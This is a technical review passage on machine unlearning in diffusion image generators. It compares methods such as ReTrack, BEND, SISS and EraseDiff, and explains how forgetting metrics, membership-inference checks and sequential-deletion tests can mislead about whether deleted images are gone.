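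The random-noise version did well on the task it was designed for. After Wu and colleagues removed aeroplanes from a CIFAR-10 model, the probability that a classifier recognised an aeroplane in the pictures for that class fell from 0.97 to 0.22, and FID on the other classes improved from 9.63 to 7.61. The method did worse on single faces. Alberti and colleagues measured an SSCD of 0.19, but FID rose from 30.3 to 117.8. Shi and colleagues measured an SSCD of 0.33 and an FID of 113.15. This is much less damage than plain ascent causes, but still far too much for a usable face generator.

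### ReTrack and the nearest retain images

A better target would be the prediction of a model that had never been trained on the forget image. Shi and colleagues designed ReTrack to calculate this prediction from the retain images.

The derivation starts from naive deletion, which picks a retain image $x$ and adds noise to get $m$. The same loss results if the program picks the noisy picture first, from the distribution $q_R$ of all noisy retain images, and then averages over the retain images that could have produced it. Each retain image gets a weight equal to the probability that $m$ came from it:

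$$w_t(m, x) = \frac{q(m\mid x)}{\sum_{x'} q(m\mid x')}$$

The loss at $m$ is then

$$\sum_{x} w_t(m,x)\,\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(m,t) - \frac{m-\gamma_t x}{\sigma_t}\right\rVert^2$$

ReTrack keeps this expression but draws $m$ from noisy versions of the forget image, so the network learns to denoise them as though they came from retain images.

The pixel from the earlier examples had a true value of 0.8, a noisy value of 0.88, $\gamma_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$. Suppose two retain images have values 0.6 and 0.2 at that position.

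| | First retain image | Second retain image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Noise that would explain 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The weighted average of the two noise values is 0.78. A network that predicts this average restores the pixel to 0.42, a blend of the two retain images, instead of 0.8.

Summing over 30,000 faces at every step would be slow, so ReTrack uses only the $k$ nearest neighbours of the forget image, usually ten, and finds them once before training. The terms all share one prediction, so they need only one forward pass. The full objective uses no gradient ascent and gives this loss a weight of $\lambda$ and naive deletion a weight of $1-\lambda$.

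### Whether the objective is unbiased

Shi and colleagues state that the loss before truncation is equivalent to naive deletion, and therefore unbiased. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it uses the same symbol for the distribution of noisy retain images and the distribution of noisy forget images. To make the losses equal, ReTrack would have to multiply its loss by $q_R(m)/q(m\mid a)$. For two typical faces at timestep 250, the logarithm of such a ratio is around −27,000, so the corrected loss would be practically zero on the noisy forget images that ReTrack trains on. ReTrack forgets faster than naive deletion because it leaves this factor out.

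For any given noisy picture, the same prediction, the weighted average, minimises both losses, so a network that could represent every possible function would minimise both at once. A real network has to trade accuracy on some inputs against accuracy on others, and the balance depends on which inputs it is trained on. This is why ReTrack needs the naive deletion term. Removing it raised FID in the T-shirt test from 2.09 to 14.22.

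There is a further difficulty with the shared optimum itself. As the first section explained, a network that fully minimised the denoising loss would copy its training images. Given a barely noisy photograph of the missing face, it would turn the photograph into somebody else's. A real retrained network would just remove the noise and return the face. The two predictions are far apart at low noise, because ReTrack's noise target for a neighbour $x$ is

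$$\epsilon + \frac{\gamma_t}{\sigma_t}(a - x)$$

On the standard schedule, $\gamma_t/\sigma_t$ is about 5.7 at timestep 50, so where two faces differ by 0.5 in a pixel value, the network's noise prediction has to be off by nearly 3 standard deviations.

The measurements fit this account. ReTrack raised the NLL of the T-shirt to 8.28, whereas the retrained model of Alberti and colleagues scored 6.17. (The two groups' figures for the original model differ by only 0.19.) On CIFAR-10, Leghettas and Püschel had the original model restore 500 test photographs from outside its training data, and the average SSCD was 0.52. ReTrack lowered the SSCD of the forget images to 0.38, so the model restores them worse than the original model restored the test photographs.

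With truncation to $k$ neighbours, even the weaker claim no longer holds. At low noise the omitted images have almost no weight, so nothing is lost. But at the last, noisiest timesteps the weight should be spread over thousands of faces, and the truncated target averages only ten that resemble the forgotten one. This error seems minor in practice. When Shi and colleagues varied $k$ from 1 to 1,000 in the T-shirt test, the NLL stayed at about 8.28 and FID moved only from 2.22 to 2.01, with a standard deviation of about 1 across runs. The naive deletion term probably helps, since noisy versions of different images overlap at those timesteps.

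### ReTrack against SISS

The table gives the averages that Shi and colleagues report for single deletions.

| Test and measure | Before | EraseDiff | SISS | ReTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, SSCD | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| CelebA-HQ, FID | 17.99 | 113.15 | 22.02 | 21.26 |
| CIFAR-10, SSCD | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, FID | 5.27 | 29.22 | 9.05 | 8.45 |
| T-shirts in samples | 0.83% | 0.0004% | 0.05% | 0% |
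| Digits, FID | 1.17 | 6.92 | 3.05 | 2.09 |

ReTrack caused more forgetting than SISS in every test and had a slightly better FID each time. This consistency is more persuasive than any single gap. On faces, SSCD differed by 0.09, while the standard deviation across the ten faces was 0.11 for SISS and 0.16 for ReTrack, so some faces must have stayed well above the average.

On Stable Diffusion, Leghettas and Püschel trained a separate model for each of the 48 memorised prompts. SISS reached an SSCD of 0.223 with a CLIP-IQA of 0.638, and ReTrack reached 0.120 with 0.685. EraseDiff's SSCD was similar to ReTrack's, at 0.108, but its CLIP-IQA was only 0.441.

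### Near-copies in the retain set

On Stable Diffusion, ReTrack's target almost never blends several plausible alternatives, although it is supposed to. Leghettas and Püschel calculated the effective number of retain images behind each target, $1/\sum w^2$, which is 2 if two images share the weight equally and 1 if one image has all of it. It was 1.00 up to timestep 400, 1.05 at timestep 800 and only about 1.4 at the last timestep.

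The weights collapse onto the nearest image because an image has so many values. In the single-pixel example, the weights were 0.56 and 0.44, and the logarithm of their ratio was 0.24. If 1,000 pixels looked like that one, the logarithm would be 240 and the nearer image would get almost all the weight. A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 values. The weights collapse in the same way over all the retain images, so truncation is not the cause. The collapse also explains why changing $k$ made so little difference.

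The winning image is the one closest to the memorised picture. Its SSCD to that picture averaged 0.36, compared with 0.17 for all the retain images, and was above 0.5, the usual threshold for a copy, for 10 of the 48 prompts. For those 10 prompts, ReTrack trains the model to replace the memorised picture with a very similar one.

Whether this is a fault depends on where the near-copy came from. If it were a real training image that nobody had asked to delete, ReTrack would be following the definition of data unlearning. But in this benchmark the retain images are the model's own outputs, so a near-copy among them is most likely a product of the memorisation that the run is meant to remove. A developer can screen the retain set with a copy detector before training. If the training data contains real duplicates, the person requesting deletion also has to decide whether the request covers them.

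### BEND: an average target and a searched loss

Leghettas and Püschel drop the weights. Their method, BEND, uses the plain average of the retain images for the prompt, 66 of them on average:

$$v = \frac{a_t - \gamma_t\,\bar{x}}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} x$$

where $S$ is the set of those images. With the rest of BEND unchanged, ReTrack's weights over the ten nearest images gave an SSCD of 0.138. The plain average of the same ten gave 0.091, and the average of all the retain images gave 0.081.

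This average is roughly what a model without the memorised image would predict at high noise, but not at low noise, where BEND lacks even the weaker form of unbiasedness. A network trained to match the average with the ordinary squared error forgets thoroughly but produces blurry pictures, because the average of 66 pictures is itself blurry.

BEND therefore splits the prediction error into seven bands of spatial frequency, from coarse to fine, and gives each band its own positive weight in the loss. In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the coarse part of the error contributed 0.16 and the fine alternation 0.04. A weight of 0.01 on the fine part reduces the total from 0.20 to 0.1604, so a sharp picture with the right composition counts as close to the blurry average. The best prediction is still the mean of the targets, because the loss with positive weights is a Bregman divergence,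 and all Bregman divergences have this property. The weights affect only which errors the network corrects first, but that order matters a great deal in a run of 24 steps.

An eighth parameter shifts weight between low and high noise levels. To set all eight, the program does the following:

1. Run unlearning with one choice of the parameters.
2. Generate pictures from the unlearned model, and score them for similarity to the memorised image, for quality and for resemblance to the retain images. Similarity below 0.1, about the level of unrelated images, earns no further credit.
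3. Move each parameter up and down in turn, repeat the run, and see how the score changes.
4. Move all the parameters in the direction that improves the score.

Three rounds took about 35 GPU-hours. Leghettas and Püschel split the 48 images into halves, searched on each half, and used each result to unlearn the other half, so no image influenced the loss that removed it.

The search was probably not worth 35 GPU-hours. On both halves, it mainly reduced the weight of the two finest bands, much like the hand-set filter that Leghettas and Püschel tested without a timestep window. Compared with that filter, the searched loss raised CLIP-IQA only from 0.791 to 0.811, with almost the same SSCD. It also improved prompt matching somewhat, but did slightly worse on two quality scores that the search had not used.

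BEND also works without prompts, using the average of the ten nearest retain images as the target. On ten CelebA-HQ faces it reached an SSCD of 0.296 and an FID of 23.8, compared with 0.393 and 25.4 when Leghettas and Püschel ran ReTrack themselves. When the new target was used with the ordinary squared error, the model forgot about as much as it did with ReTrack, so the target contributed little to the extra forgetting here. SSCD for individual faces ranged from 0.14 to 0.70, so an average below 0.3 does not guarantee that any one person's face has been forgotten.

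### Deleting 48 images at once

Earlier tests on Stable Diffusion started from a fresh copy of the model for each prompt, which no company could do for every deletion request. Leghettas and Püschel removed all 48 memorised images from one model. Their program cycles through the images and checks each one every eight steps by generating pictures from its prompt. It stops applying the forget loss to an image once the image is gone, and resumes if the image starts to come back. Without this rule, the easily forgotten images would keep losing quality while the program was still removing the harder ones.

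The experiments compared BEND with three ways of using ReTrack: 48 separate models, one model that deletes the images in sequence, and one model trained on all the images with BEND's procedure. CLIP-T measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

| Method | SSCD | CLIP-IQA | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.287 |
| ReTrack, 48 models | 0.120 | 0.685 | 0.259 |
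| ReTrack, in sequence | 0.110 | 0.676 | 0.241 |
| ReTrack, jointly | 0.094 | 0.636 | 0.248 |
| BEND, jointly | 0.084 | 0.811 | 0.246 |

BEND's advantage is in quality. Its CLIP-IQA was higher than joint ReTrack's for 45 of the 48 prompts, and the two quality scores not used in the search also favoured BEND. Joint ReTrack produced visibly degraded pictures for 8 to 18 prompts, depending on the random seed, and BEND for at most one. ReTrack's failures tended to be blurred, while BEND's were sharp pictures of the wrong thing. BEND lost as much agreement with the prompt as joint ReTrack did. The difference in SSCD between the two methods is too small to be statistically significant, and when the prompt was paraphrased, joint ReTrack's similarity was lower (0.081 against 0.098).

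Some of the improvement comes from the joint procedure itself. BEND took 39 to 49 minutes on one consumer graphics card, not counting the search, whereas the 48 separate ReTrack models took 5.7 hours. BEND still needed the retain loss, even with a fixed target. When Leghettas and Püschel removed the retain loss, SSCD fell to 0.019, but CLIP-IQA dropped to 0.633 and pictures from unrelated prompts also got worse.

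### A target for the whole distribution

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, set a target for everything the model generates instead of for single predictions. They look for the distribution $p$ that stays as close as possible to the original model's distribution $q$, on the condition that its Kullback-Leibler divergence from each forget image's distribution $q_i$ is at least a chosen threshold $b_i$. The solution is a subtraction:

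$$p^* \propto q - \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i$$

If the forget images make up 1% of the data and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 0.01 in the right proportions, the subtraction leaves exactly the retain distribution. SISS starts from the same subtraction.

The method still uses ascent to reach this target. It trains on the retain loss minus a weighted loss for each forget image, raising an image's weight while its threshold is unmet and lowering it afterwards. The threshold thus caps the ascent on each image separately. In a test with only three CelebA-HQ faces, these adjusted weights changed the model less than equal weights did for the same similarity on the worst-forgotten face, because the faces that were harder to forget got larger weights. As with early stopping, nobody knows the right thresholds in advance. Khalafi and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if the network can represent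 any distribution, but they warn that a real network may fall well short of the target when the forget and retain data are closely entangled, as faces are.

### Edited copies as targets

In *Unlearning the Unpromptable*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the target with an image editor that changes the identity of the face and keeps the rest of the photograph. The network learns to denoise the original photograph into the edited one. For the pixel in the earlier examples, an edit from 0.8 to 0.2 changes the noise target from 0.5 to 0.95. Where the editor changes nothing, the target is still the true noise, so the network is trained on that part of the forget image as usual. The method therefore reinforces whatever the model has memorised of the background.

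When the forget and retain gradients conflict, the method subtracts the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient. The remainder is perpendicular to the retain gradient, so to a first approximation it doesn't change the retain loss. EraseDiff resolves the same conflict in favour of forgetting.

The approach can also remove some of a prompt's outputs and keep others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a generator that sometimes draws the sultan Saladin as a salad. They argue from linear regression that replacing a training example with a similar one can disturb a model less than deleting it. This is useful for someone fixing a product, but it leaves the result closer to the original model than a retrained model would be. In the 50-face comparison by Kim and colleagues described earlier, a method of this kind produced less forgetting than SISS.

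### What a target costs

Nobody has properly compared these targets with preference optimisation. The EraseDiff, ReTrack and BEND papers do not test DPO or KTO, and Khalafi and colleagues compare with equally weighted ascent in their test on faces. Lee and colleagues show that DUO, the DPO method for removing concepts, damages other pictures when it has no prompts to work with. But DUO relies on pairs with different prompts, so this result is weak evidence about DPO with random retain faces. The published average SSCD scores are close, at 0.369 for DPO in Park and Park's test and 0.41 for ReTrack in its own, but the tests used different faces and ran for 60 and 40 steps respectively.

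The methods differ more clearly in what they require. Gradient ascent and NPO need only the forget image. DPO also needs acceptable pictures, but any varied supply will do. ReTrack searches the retain set for neighbours, so the developer must still have the training data, or generate a substitute and check it for copies. BEND needs a representative set of retain images for each deletion, and also a neighbour search if the developer wants the last few hundredths of the CLIP-IQA score. Edited targets require an editing model that can change a face convincingly, and retain images for the other half of the loss.

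*Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) describes a method that uses no retain data, only the images to be forgotten, and has removed whole classes from small models. But it needs several separately trained copies of the model to estimate how far each weight can safely move, so Shi and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

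## How scores for forgetting can mislead

Most comparisons between these methods rely on SSCD, the similarity between the deleted image and the model's attempt to reproduce it. A low SSCD shows only that the two pictures differ. The new picture may still be poor, and the model may still treat the deleted image differently than a model retrained without it would.

### Low similarity from ruined pictures

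Gradient ascent and EraseDiff usually get the lowest SSCD similarity scores because they produce noise or blur, which doesn't resemble any photograph. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, deleted 48 memorised images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 one after another. They counted a deletion as successful if none of 16 final pictures was a copy and the pictures' average CLIP-IQA, a measure of image quality, was at least 0.35.

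| Method | SSCD | CLIP-IQA | Successful deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.655 | 0.811 | 0% |
| Naive deletion | 0.252 | 0.717 | 25.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.021 | 0.187 | 0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.123 | 0.531 | 43.8% |
| The method of Jeong and colleagues | 0.149 | 0.805 | 98.6% |

Gradient ascent had by far the lowest SSCD score but never succeeded. The score alone is suspicious, because Leghettas and Püschel give about 0.1 as the score for unrelated images. EraseDiff also had a lower SSCD score than the most successful method, but it failed on more than half of the prompts.

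SSCD can rank methods wrongly even when they all work fairly well. Two variants of the method in the last row reached SSCDs of 0.106 and 0.116 but succeeded on only 94% and 92% of the prompts. Once the score is close to the level of unrelated pictures, a further drop is probably weak evidence of more forgetting.

A low average can also hide copies. Naive deletion failed on three quarters of the prompts even though its average SSCD was only 0.252. A model that still copied the image in a quarter of its pictures would average 0.25 if the copies scored 0.7 and the rest 0.1. Experimenters should report the highest scores as well as the mean.

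### Rescaling the change before measuring it

Park and Park designed a normalised SSCD to expose ruined pictures. It compares methods by the kind of change they make to a picture, with the size of the change held fixed:

1. Add noise to the deleted photograph and let the unlearned model restore it.
2. Subtract the original from the restored picture, pixel by pixel.
3. Stretch or shrink this difference until its length is 100, which for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is about 0.23 per pixel value.
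4. Add the rescaled difference back to the original, and compute the SSCD between the result and the original.

(The published formula divides the difference by the square of its length, which must be a misprint. It would shrink almost every change until it was invisible and put all the scores near 1.)

Rescaling sets the restored picture's distance from the original to 100. A restored picture at a distance of 200 therefore becomes an even blend of the two, while one at a distance of 50 has its change doubled. Random noise of this standard size only makes a face grainy, so the copy detector still recognises it and the score stays high. A change of the same size to the facial features gives a lower score.

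The table shows results for the unrestricted methods on the six CelebA-HQ faces, restored from two noise levels. Lower is better for both scores.

| Method | SSCD, timestep 250 | Normalised | SSCD, timestep 500 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive deletion | 0.874 | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.641 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.131 | 0.548 | 0.002 | 0.783 |
| EraseDiff | 0.133 | 0.551 | 0.096 | 0.517 |
| SISS | 0.336 | 0.430 | 0.299 | 0.501 |
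| DPO | 0.369 | 0.404 | 0.313 | 0.459 |
| KTO | 0.363 | 0.366 | 0.289 | 0.442 |

At timestep 250, the normalised score moves gradient ascent and EraseDiff from the top two places to just above naive deletion, and puts KTO first. At timestep 500, gradient ascent falls from best to worst. For SISS at timestep 250, restricting the forget loss to certain timesteps and coarse detail made the ordinary SSCD slightly worse (0.345) but improved the normalised score to 0.349.

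The normalised score also has a serious weakness, because it ignores the size of the change. A model that moved every pixel one hundredth of the way towards a different face would get the same score as a model that produced that face, although the first has forgotten almost nothing. It is therefore meaningful only alongside the ordinary score. The normalised score also relies on 100 being a sensible length, and another length might rank the methods differently. When the rescaling is large, the detector scores a picture quite unlike anything the model produced.

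### Less likely than an image the model never saw

Even a perfect similarity score would not show whether a model had forgotten too much. Experimenters need a retrained model to check that, and the T-shirt test by Alberti and colleagues includes one. The table shows how improbable the T-shirt is under each model.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Difference from retrained model |
|---|---|---|
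| Before unlearning | 1.00 | −5.17 |
| Naive deletion | 1.19 | −4.98 |
| Retrained | 6.17 | 0 |
| SISS | 8.09 | +1.92 |
| EraseDiff | 12.04 | +5.87 |
| Gradient ascent | 15.79 | +9.62 |

SISS brought the T-shirt image's log-likelihood much closer to its value under the retrained model, but overshot. Gradient ascent overshot so far that the final model was almost twice as far from that value as the original model had been. If the unit is bits per pixel, as is usual for this measure, even SISS made the 784-pixel image about $2^{1500}$ times less likely than retraining did.

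Alberti and colleagues nevertheless treat a higher value as better without limit. They call SISS a Pareto improvement over the retrained model, meaning it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. Their figures don't support this, because the digits had a lower Inception Score after SISS (9.2) than after retraining (9.6). More fundamentally, the stated goal is to behave like the retrained model, so no method can do better than that model.

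Which method ranks higher can depend on what counts as a better score. Shi and colleagues also treat higher values as better, and report 4.53 for SISS and 8.28 for ReTrack on the same pretrained model, which puts ReTrack far ahead. Measured by distance from 6.17, SISS is slightly ahead, at 1.64 against 2.11. Neither comparison settles which method is better, because the model still drew an occasional T-shirt after SISS and never did after ReTrack.

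In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that still recognise slightly altered copies of a deleted image when a retrained classifier does not. They call the opposite error, over-forgetting, "more tolerable" because the model has then lost the ability to recognise the deleted images.

A model can forget too much by one measure and too little by another. In one experiment, half the images in one class of CIFAR-10 were deleted. A classifier retrained without them got 9.5% of them wrong, while the classifier after gradient ascent got 61.4% wrong. Yet the gradient ascent classifier relearned the images in one pass through the data, whereas the retrained one needed about 17. An attacker could also still identify every deleted image as training data from the gradient ascent classifier's outputs.

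### Detecting that an image was deleted

That attack is an example of membership inference, which means guessing whether an image was in a model's training data, usually from the model's loss on that image. Models tend to have lower losses on their training images, so the attacker chooses a threshold and guesses that any image with a loss below it was in the training data. Researchers often use the attack to test unlearning, and they count a deletion as successful if the attacker guesses that the deleted image was never in the data.

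An extremely high loss also passes this test. Park and Park applied two published attacks, SecMI and PIAN, to the face model. Both score an image based on the model's prediction errors.

| Images and model | SecMI | PIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, original model | about 9.9 | 1.42 |
| Held-out images, original model | 13.04 | 1.60 |
| Deleted images, after SISS | 1,191 | 414.6 |
| Deleted images, after restricted SISS | 56.35 | 72.84 |

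The original model never saw the held-out images, so their row is a rough guide to the right score for a deleted image. Their average SecMI score is about 1.3 times that of the training images. After SISS, the deleted images score 91 times as high as the held-out ones. An attacker with a threshold of 11 would conclude that the model had never seen the deleted images, but one who looked for extreme values could easily pick them out. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses the term "deletion inference" for telling a deleted example apart from one that nobody deleted.

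Restricting the forget loss reduced the SecMI score by a factor of 21 and the PIAN score by a factor of nearly 6. The deleted images still scored about 4 times the held-out average on SecMI and 46 times on PIAN, so the deletion remained detectable, at least by PIAN. The attacks may also understate the remaining change, because the restricted loss never trains the network at timesteps below 250, and an attack that measures errors there would miss much of the change at middle timesteps.

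The effect looks much milder when measured by negative log-likelihood. On the same six faces, Alberti and colleagues found that SISS raised the negative log-likelihood only from 1.257 to 1.442. An experimenter who reported that measure alone would probably not suspect a problem.

These attacks require the attacker to already have the photograph, and they show only that someone deleted it. This hardly matters for a celebrity portrait, but for a photograph from a clinic's records, the fact that it was ever in the training data may be sensitive, and over-forgetting can reveal it. Visible damage could reveal it too. In Park and Park's chatbot ratings, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the restored faces an average realism score of 0.00 after ordinary SISS and 0.50 after restricted SISS.

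An attacker who has kept an earlier version of the model can also compare its outputs with the new version's. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) did this with classifiers before and after a deletion. In many cases, the comparison was better than an ordinary attack on the original model at revealing that the deleted example had been in the training data. The same kind of comparison is possible with open image generators, since anyone may have downloaded the old weights. Avoiding over-forgetting should make the two models' outputs differ less, but even exact retraining leaves some difference for an attacker to find.

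A failed membership inference attack does not prove that a model has forgotten an image. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) warns against using these attacks to audit unlearning, because an example that is safe now can become vulnerable once other examples are removed from the dataset. An attacker might request deletions chosen to expose someone else's data.

### Damage to similar images

FID can miss damage to images similar to the deleted one. Suppose a deletion ruins only the faces that closely resemble the deleted one, and these make up 0.1% of the model's output. A batch of 10,000 pictures would then contain about ten ruined faces, which would hardly affect FID.

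Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek found this kind of damage in concept unlearning (*Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*, 2024). After they removed Van Gogh's style with EraseDiff and another method, the model also became worse at Vermeer's. Yet FID stayed within 0.5 of the other models they compared, and the score for matching captions within 0.2. They propose generating pictures from the same prompts and random seeds before and after unlearning, and measuring how different each pair looks. This detects local damage well if the prompts cover subjects close to the deleted one. However, because it measures similarity to the original model rather than a retrained one, it suits only pictures that the deletion should not change.

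Jeong and colleagues found a similar gap between general and local quality. After unlearning with EraseDiff, the model's images for ordinary captions had a CLIP-IQA score of 0.889, about the same as the original model's 0.887, but its images for the deleted images' prompts scored only 0.531. Testing only with ordinary captions would have missed this damage.

For single faces, the most direct evidence comes from Park and Park, who restored the five nearest neighbours of each deleted face. From timestep 250, the neighbours' similarity to their originals was 0.882 before unlearning and 0.881 after SISS, so the model had not forgotten them. Their aesthetic scores fell slightly, and restricting SISS reversed the drop. From timestep 500, however, the aesthetic score fell from 6.75 to 6.53 after SISS, and restricting SISS raised it only to 6.59.

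This is reassuring but limited. The test covers at most thirty neighbours, all training images, and starts from noisy versions in which much of each face is still visible. It can't show whether the model now generates people of that general appearance less often when it starts from pure noise. It also doesn't separate other photographs of the same person from photographs of different people who look similar.

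### Gaps in the standard tests

Only the T-shirt test compares unlearning with retraining, and it is the least realistic of the three. Without a retrained model, researchers have to decide how low SSCD should go on faces. Khalafi and colleagues judged by eye that a score of about 0.3 meant complete forgetting, while other papers use thresholds of 0.5 or 0.7. They also add noise only up to timestep 200, which leaves more of the face visible than the usual 250, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores from the usual setup. A laboratory could retrain the face model without a handful of faces, which would take far less compute than retraining Stable Diffusion. A check that takes even less compute would be to have the original model restore comparable faces that it never saw and use their scores as the target.

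On Stable Diffusion, where the forget and retain sets are images the model generated, the test measures only whether fine-tuning stops the model from producing copies in response to a prompt. Nobody knows what a retrained model would generate for that prompt.

If none of the sixteen pictures for a prompt is a copy, the true rate of copying could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take 299 pictures without a copy. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* used 500 pictures per caption in the original search for memorised images, so the standard test of sixteen is a much less thorough check for leftover copies.

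Success rates from different papers measure different things. Alberti and colleagues require acceptable image quality throughout the run, whereas Jeong and colleagues check only the final pictures. Park and Park define success as the absence of copies and report quality separately, so a method that turned every picture into noise would have a perfect success rate.

Editing the prompts by hand also makes the image easier to unlearn, but someone trying to recover it would more likely use the original caption. Alberti and colleagues found that unlearning with naive deletion and EraseDiff carried over poorly from the edited prompts to the originals. Unlearning with SISS carried over better, though not completely. Results on edited prompts alone are therefore likely to overstate how much a model has forgotten.

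Newer models may need different tests. Stable Diffusion 3 rarely reproduces the images that version 1.4 memorised, so its failure to copy them after unlearning is only weak evidence of forgetting. When Park and Park tested restricted SISS on this model with the original prompts, it had a 14% lower SSCD than ordinary SISS, but only a 2% lower normalised SSCD (0.707 against 0.724). Most of the apparent gain therefore disappears when the size of the change is held fixed.

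## Deleted images that return after later updates

Models are usually tested just after an image has been removed. But a company that accepts deletion requests will keep receiving them, and each new deletion changes the same weights that earlier ones adjusted. A model can therefore pass every test and still generate the deleted image months later, without being trained on it again.

The first evidence on repeated deletion came from Alberti and colleagues, who used SISS to delete 50 celebrity faces one after another, with 60 steps for each. The final model had an FID of 20.3, which they took as a sign that the model stays stable over time. But FID measures only image quality, so it would probably have been good even if the model had recovered all 50 faces. They did not report whether the final model could once again generate the faces deleted first.

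### Three hundred deletions from one model

In September 2026, Kim and colleagues supplied the missing check. They deleted up to 300 faces, 1% of CelebA-HQ, from a single model. Each deletion started from the weights that the previous one had left:

$$\theta_i = U(\theta_{i-1};\, a_i, R)$$

Here $U$ is the unlearning method, $a_i$ is the $i$-th face and $R$ is the retain set. They removed all 300 faces from $R$ before the first deletion, so later runs could not bring a face back by training on it.

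They tested each face with the usual restoration from timestep 250 and counted it as forgotten if its SSCD, $s_i(\theta)$, was below 0.7. After $K$ deletions, they calculated two rates:

$$\text{Final success} = \frac{\#\{i : s_i(\theta_K) < 0.7\}}{K}$$

$$\text{Final reappearance} = \frac{\#\{i : s_i(\theta_i) < 0.7 \text{ and } s_i(\theta_K) \ge 0.7\}}{\#\{i : s_i(\theta_i) < 0.7\}}$$

Final success is a share of all faces, while final reappearance is a share of only those that passed the test right after their own deletion. In one run of SISS, 298 of the 300 faces passed at first and 29 of them later returned, so final reappearance was 9.7% (29 of 298) and final success was 89.7% (269 of 300).

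The table gives averages over three runs. LASTING is the method Kim and colleagues propose. Prompt-Free trains the model towards edited copies of the faces.

| Method | Reappearance after 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 | Final success after 300 | FID after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.00% | 3.67% | 4.33% | 7.93% | 91.67% | 21.76 |
| ReTrack | 2.21% | 3.29% | 10.23% | 49.84% | 43.11% | 28.30 |
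| EraseDiff | 12.30% | 26.24% | 51.99% | 53.89% | 45.44% | 134.95 |
| Prompt-Free | 22.67% | 24.67% | 44.17% | 52.33% | 47.67% | 21.91 |
| Khalafi and colleagues | 0.67% | 3.33% | 12.06% | 19.06% | 80.89% | 33.36 |
| LASTING | 0.00% | 1.33% | 3.01% | 3.12% | 96.78% | 23.14 |

After 50 deletions, ReTrack and SISS had almost the same reappearance rate. After 300, half of the faces that ReTrack had removed were back, so a shorter experiment would have missed its main weakness. The early result for SISS was also weak evidence, because Prompt-Free finished with nearly the same FID as SISS even though more than half of the faces it had deleted returned.

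Testing each face only right after its deletion would also have been misleading. For SISS, the average similarity measured this way was 0.37 over the first 50 faces and 0.29 over all 300, so deletion seemed to be getting more effective even though some of the faces deleted earlier were returning.

Some of these averages come from runs with very different results. With the method of Khalafi and colleagues, 55.5% of the faces returned in one run, so, given the average, fewer than 2% must have returned in each of the other two. The reappearance rate also depends on the choice of faces. For SISS, it was 20.5% and 14.5% on two other sets of 200 faces, compared with 5.5% in a single run on the original set, so the table's figures for SISS are probably too favourable. EraseDiff did better than SISS on one of these sets, at 7.2%. LASTING stayed between 1.0% and 2.5% on all three sets.

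The final count also leaves out faces that return and then disappear again. In the SISS run with 298 initial successes, 70 faces later rose to 0.7 or above, but 41 of them had dropped back by the end. With LASTING, 21 faces returned and 14 of them had dropped back by the end. If a company released a new version of its model after every few deletions, some of those versions could reproduce faces that the final test would count as forgotten.

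### Return of a memory or repair of a skill

A higher similarity score doesn't prove that the model has relearned a face. A model retrained without the face might also restore it fairly well from timestep 250. If a deletion goes too far and damages the model's general ability to restore faces, later training on the retain set may only repair that damage. Average similarity rose after deletion for every method, including SISS (from 0.29 to 0.42) and LASTING (from 0.24 to 0.40). Kim and colleagues did not compare these scores with a retrained model's, so it is unclear how much of the rise is repair.

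The reappearance rate also depends on how much of the face is visible when the restoration starts. When Kim and colleagues started from timestep 350, where less is visible, the rate fell from 59.8% to 17.1% for EraseDiff and from 56.6% to 31.2% for ReTrack. It fell much less for SISS, from 9.2% to 6.4%, and for LASTING, from 2.9% to 2.6%.

Experiments on classifiers show that both explanations can be right. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) ran three rounds of deletion on each classifier. One classifier sorted photographs by age group and had to forget 20 people in each round. After the first round of SalUn, which retrains selected weights on random labels, it got the age group right for 21% of the forgotten photographs, compared with 74% for a retrained classifier. After the third round, the SalUn classifier got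 52% right for the people deleted in the first two rounds, and the retrained classifier got 67%. Under their definition, the rise from 21% to 52% is a failure, but it brought the SalUn classifier closer to the retrained one.

Deleting whole classes gave a different result. A classifier retrained without a class never recognises it, so any recovered accuracy on that class is a real failure. After plain gradient ascent was used to delete three classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on them was 16%. It rose to 69% after the next three classes were deleted.

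### Thirty memorised images in Stable Diffusion

The repair explanation applies less to the Stable Diffusion test, because generation starts from pure noise and the model has to produce the whole picture. Kim and colleagues deleted 30 memorised images in sequence and tested each with its original caption and an edited one, which gave 60 cases. They counted a case as forgotten if a classifier found no copies among 16 pictures.

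| Method | Final success | Reappearance |
|---|---|---|
| SISS | 66.67% | 22.45% |
| EraseDiff | 61.67% | 31.25% |
| ReTrack | 93.33% | 6.90% |
| Prompt-Free | 81.67% | 10.20% |
| Khalafi and colleagues | 61.67% | 31.25% |
| LASTING | 88.33% | 5.88% |

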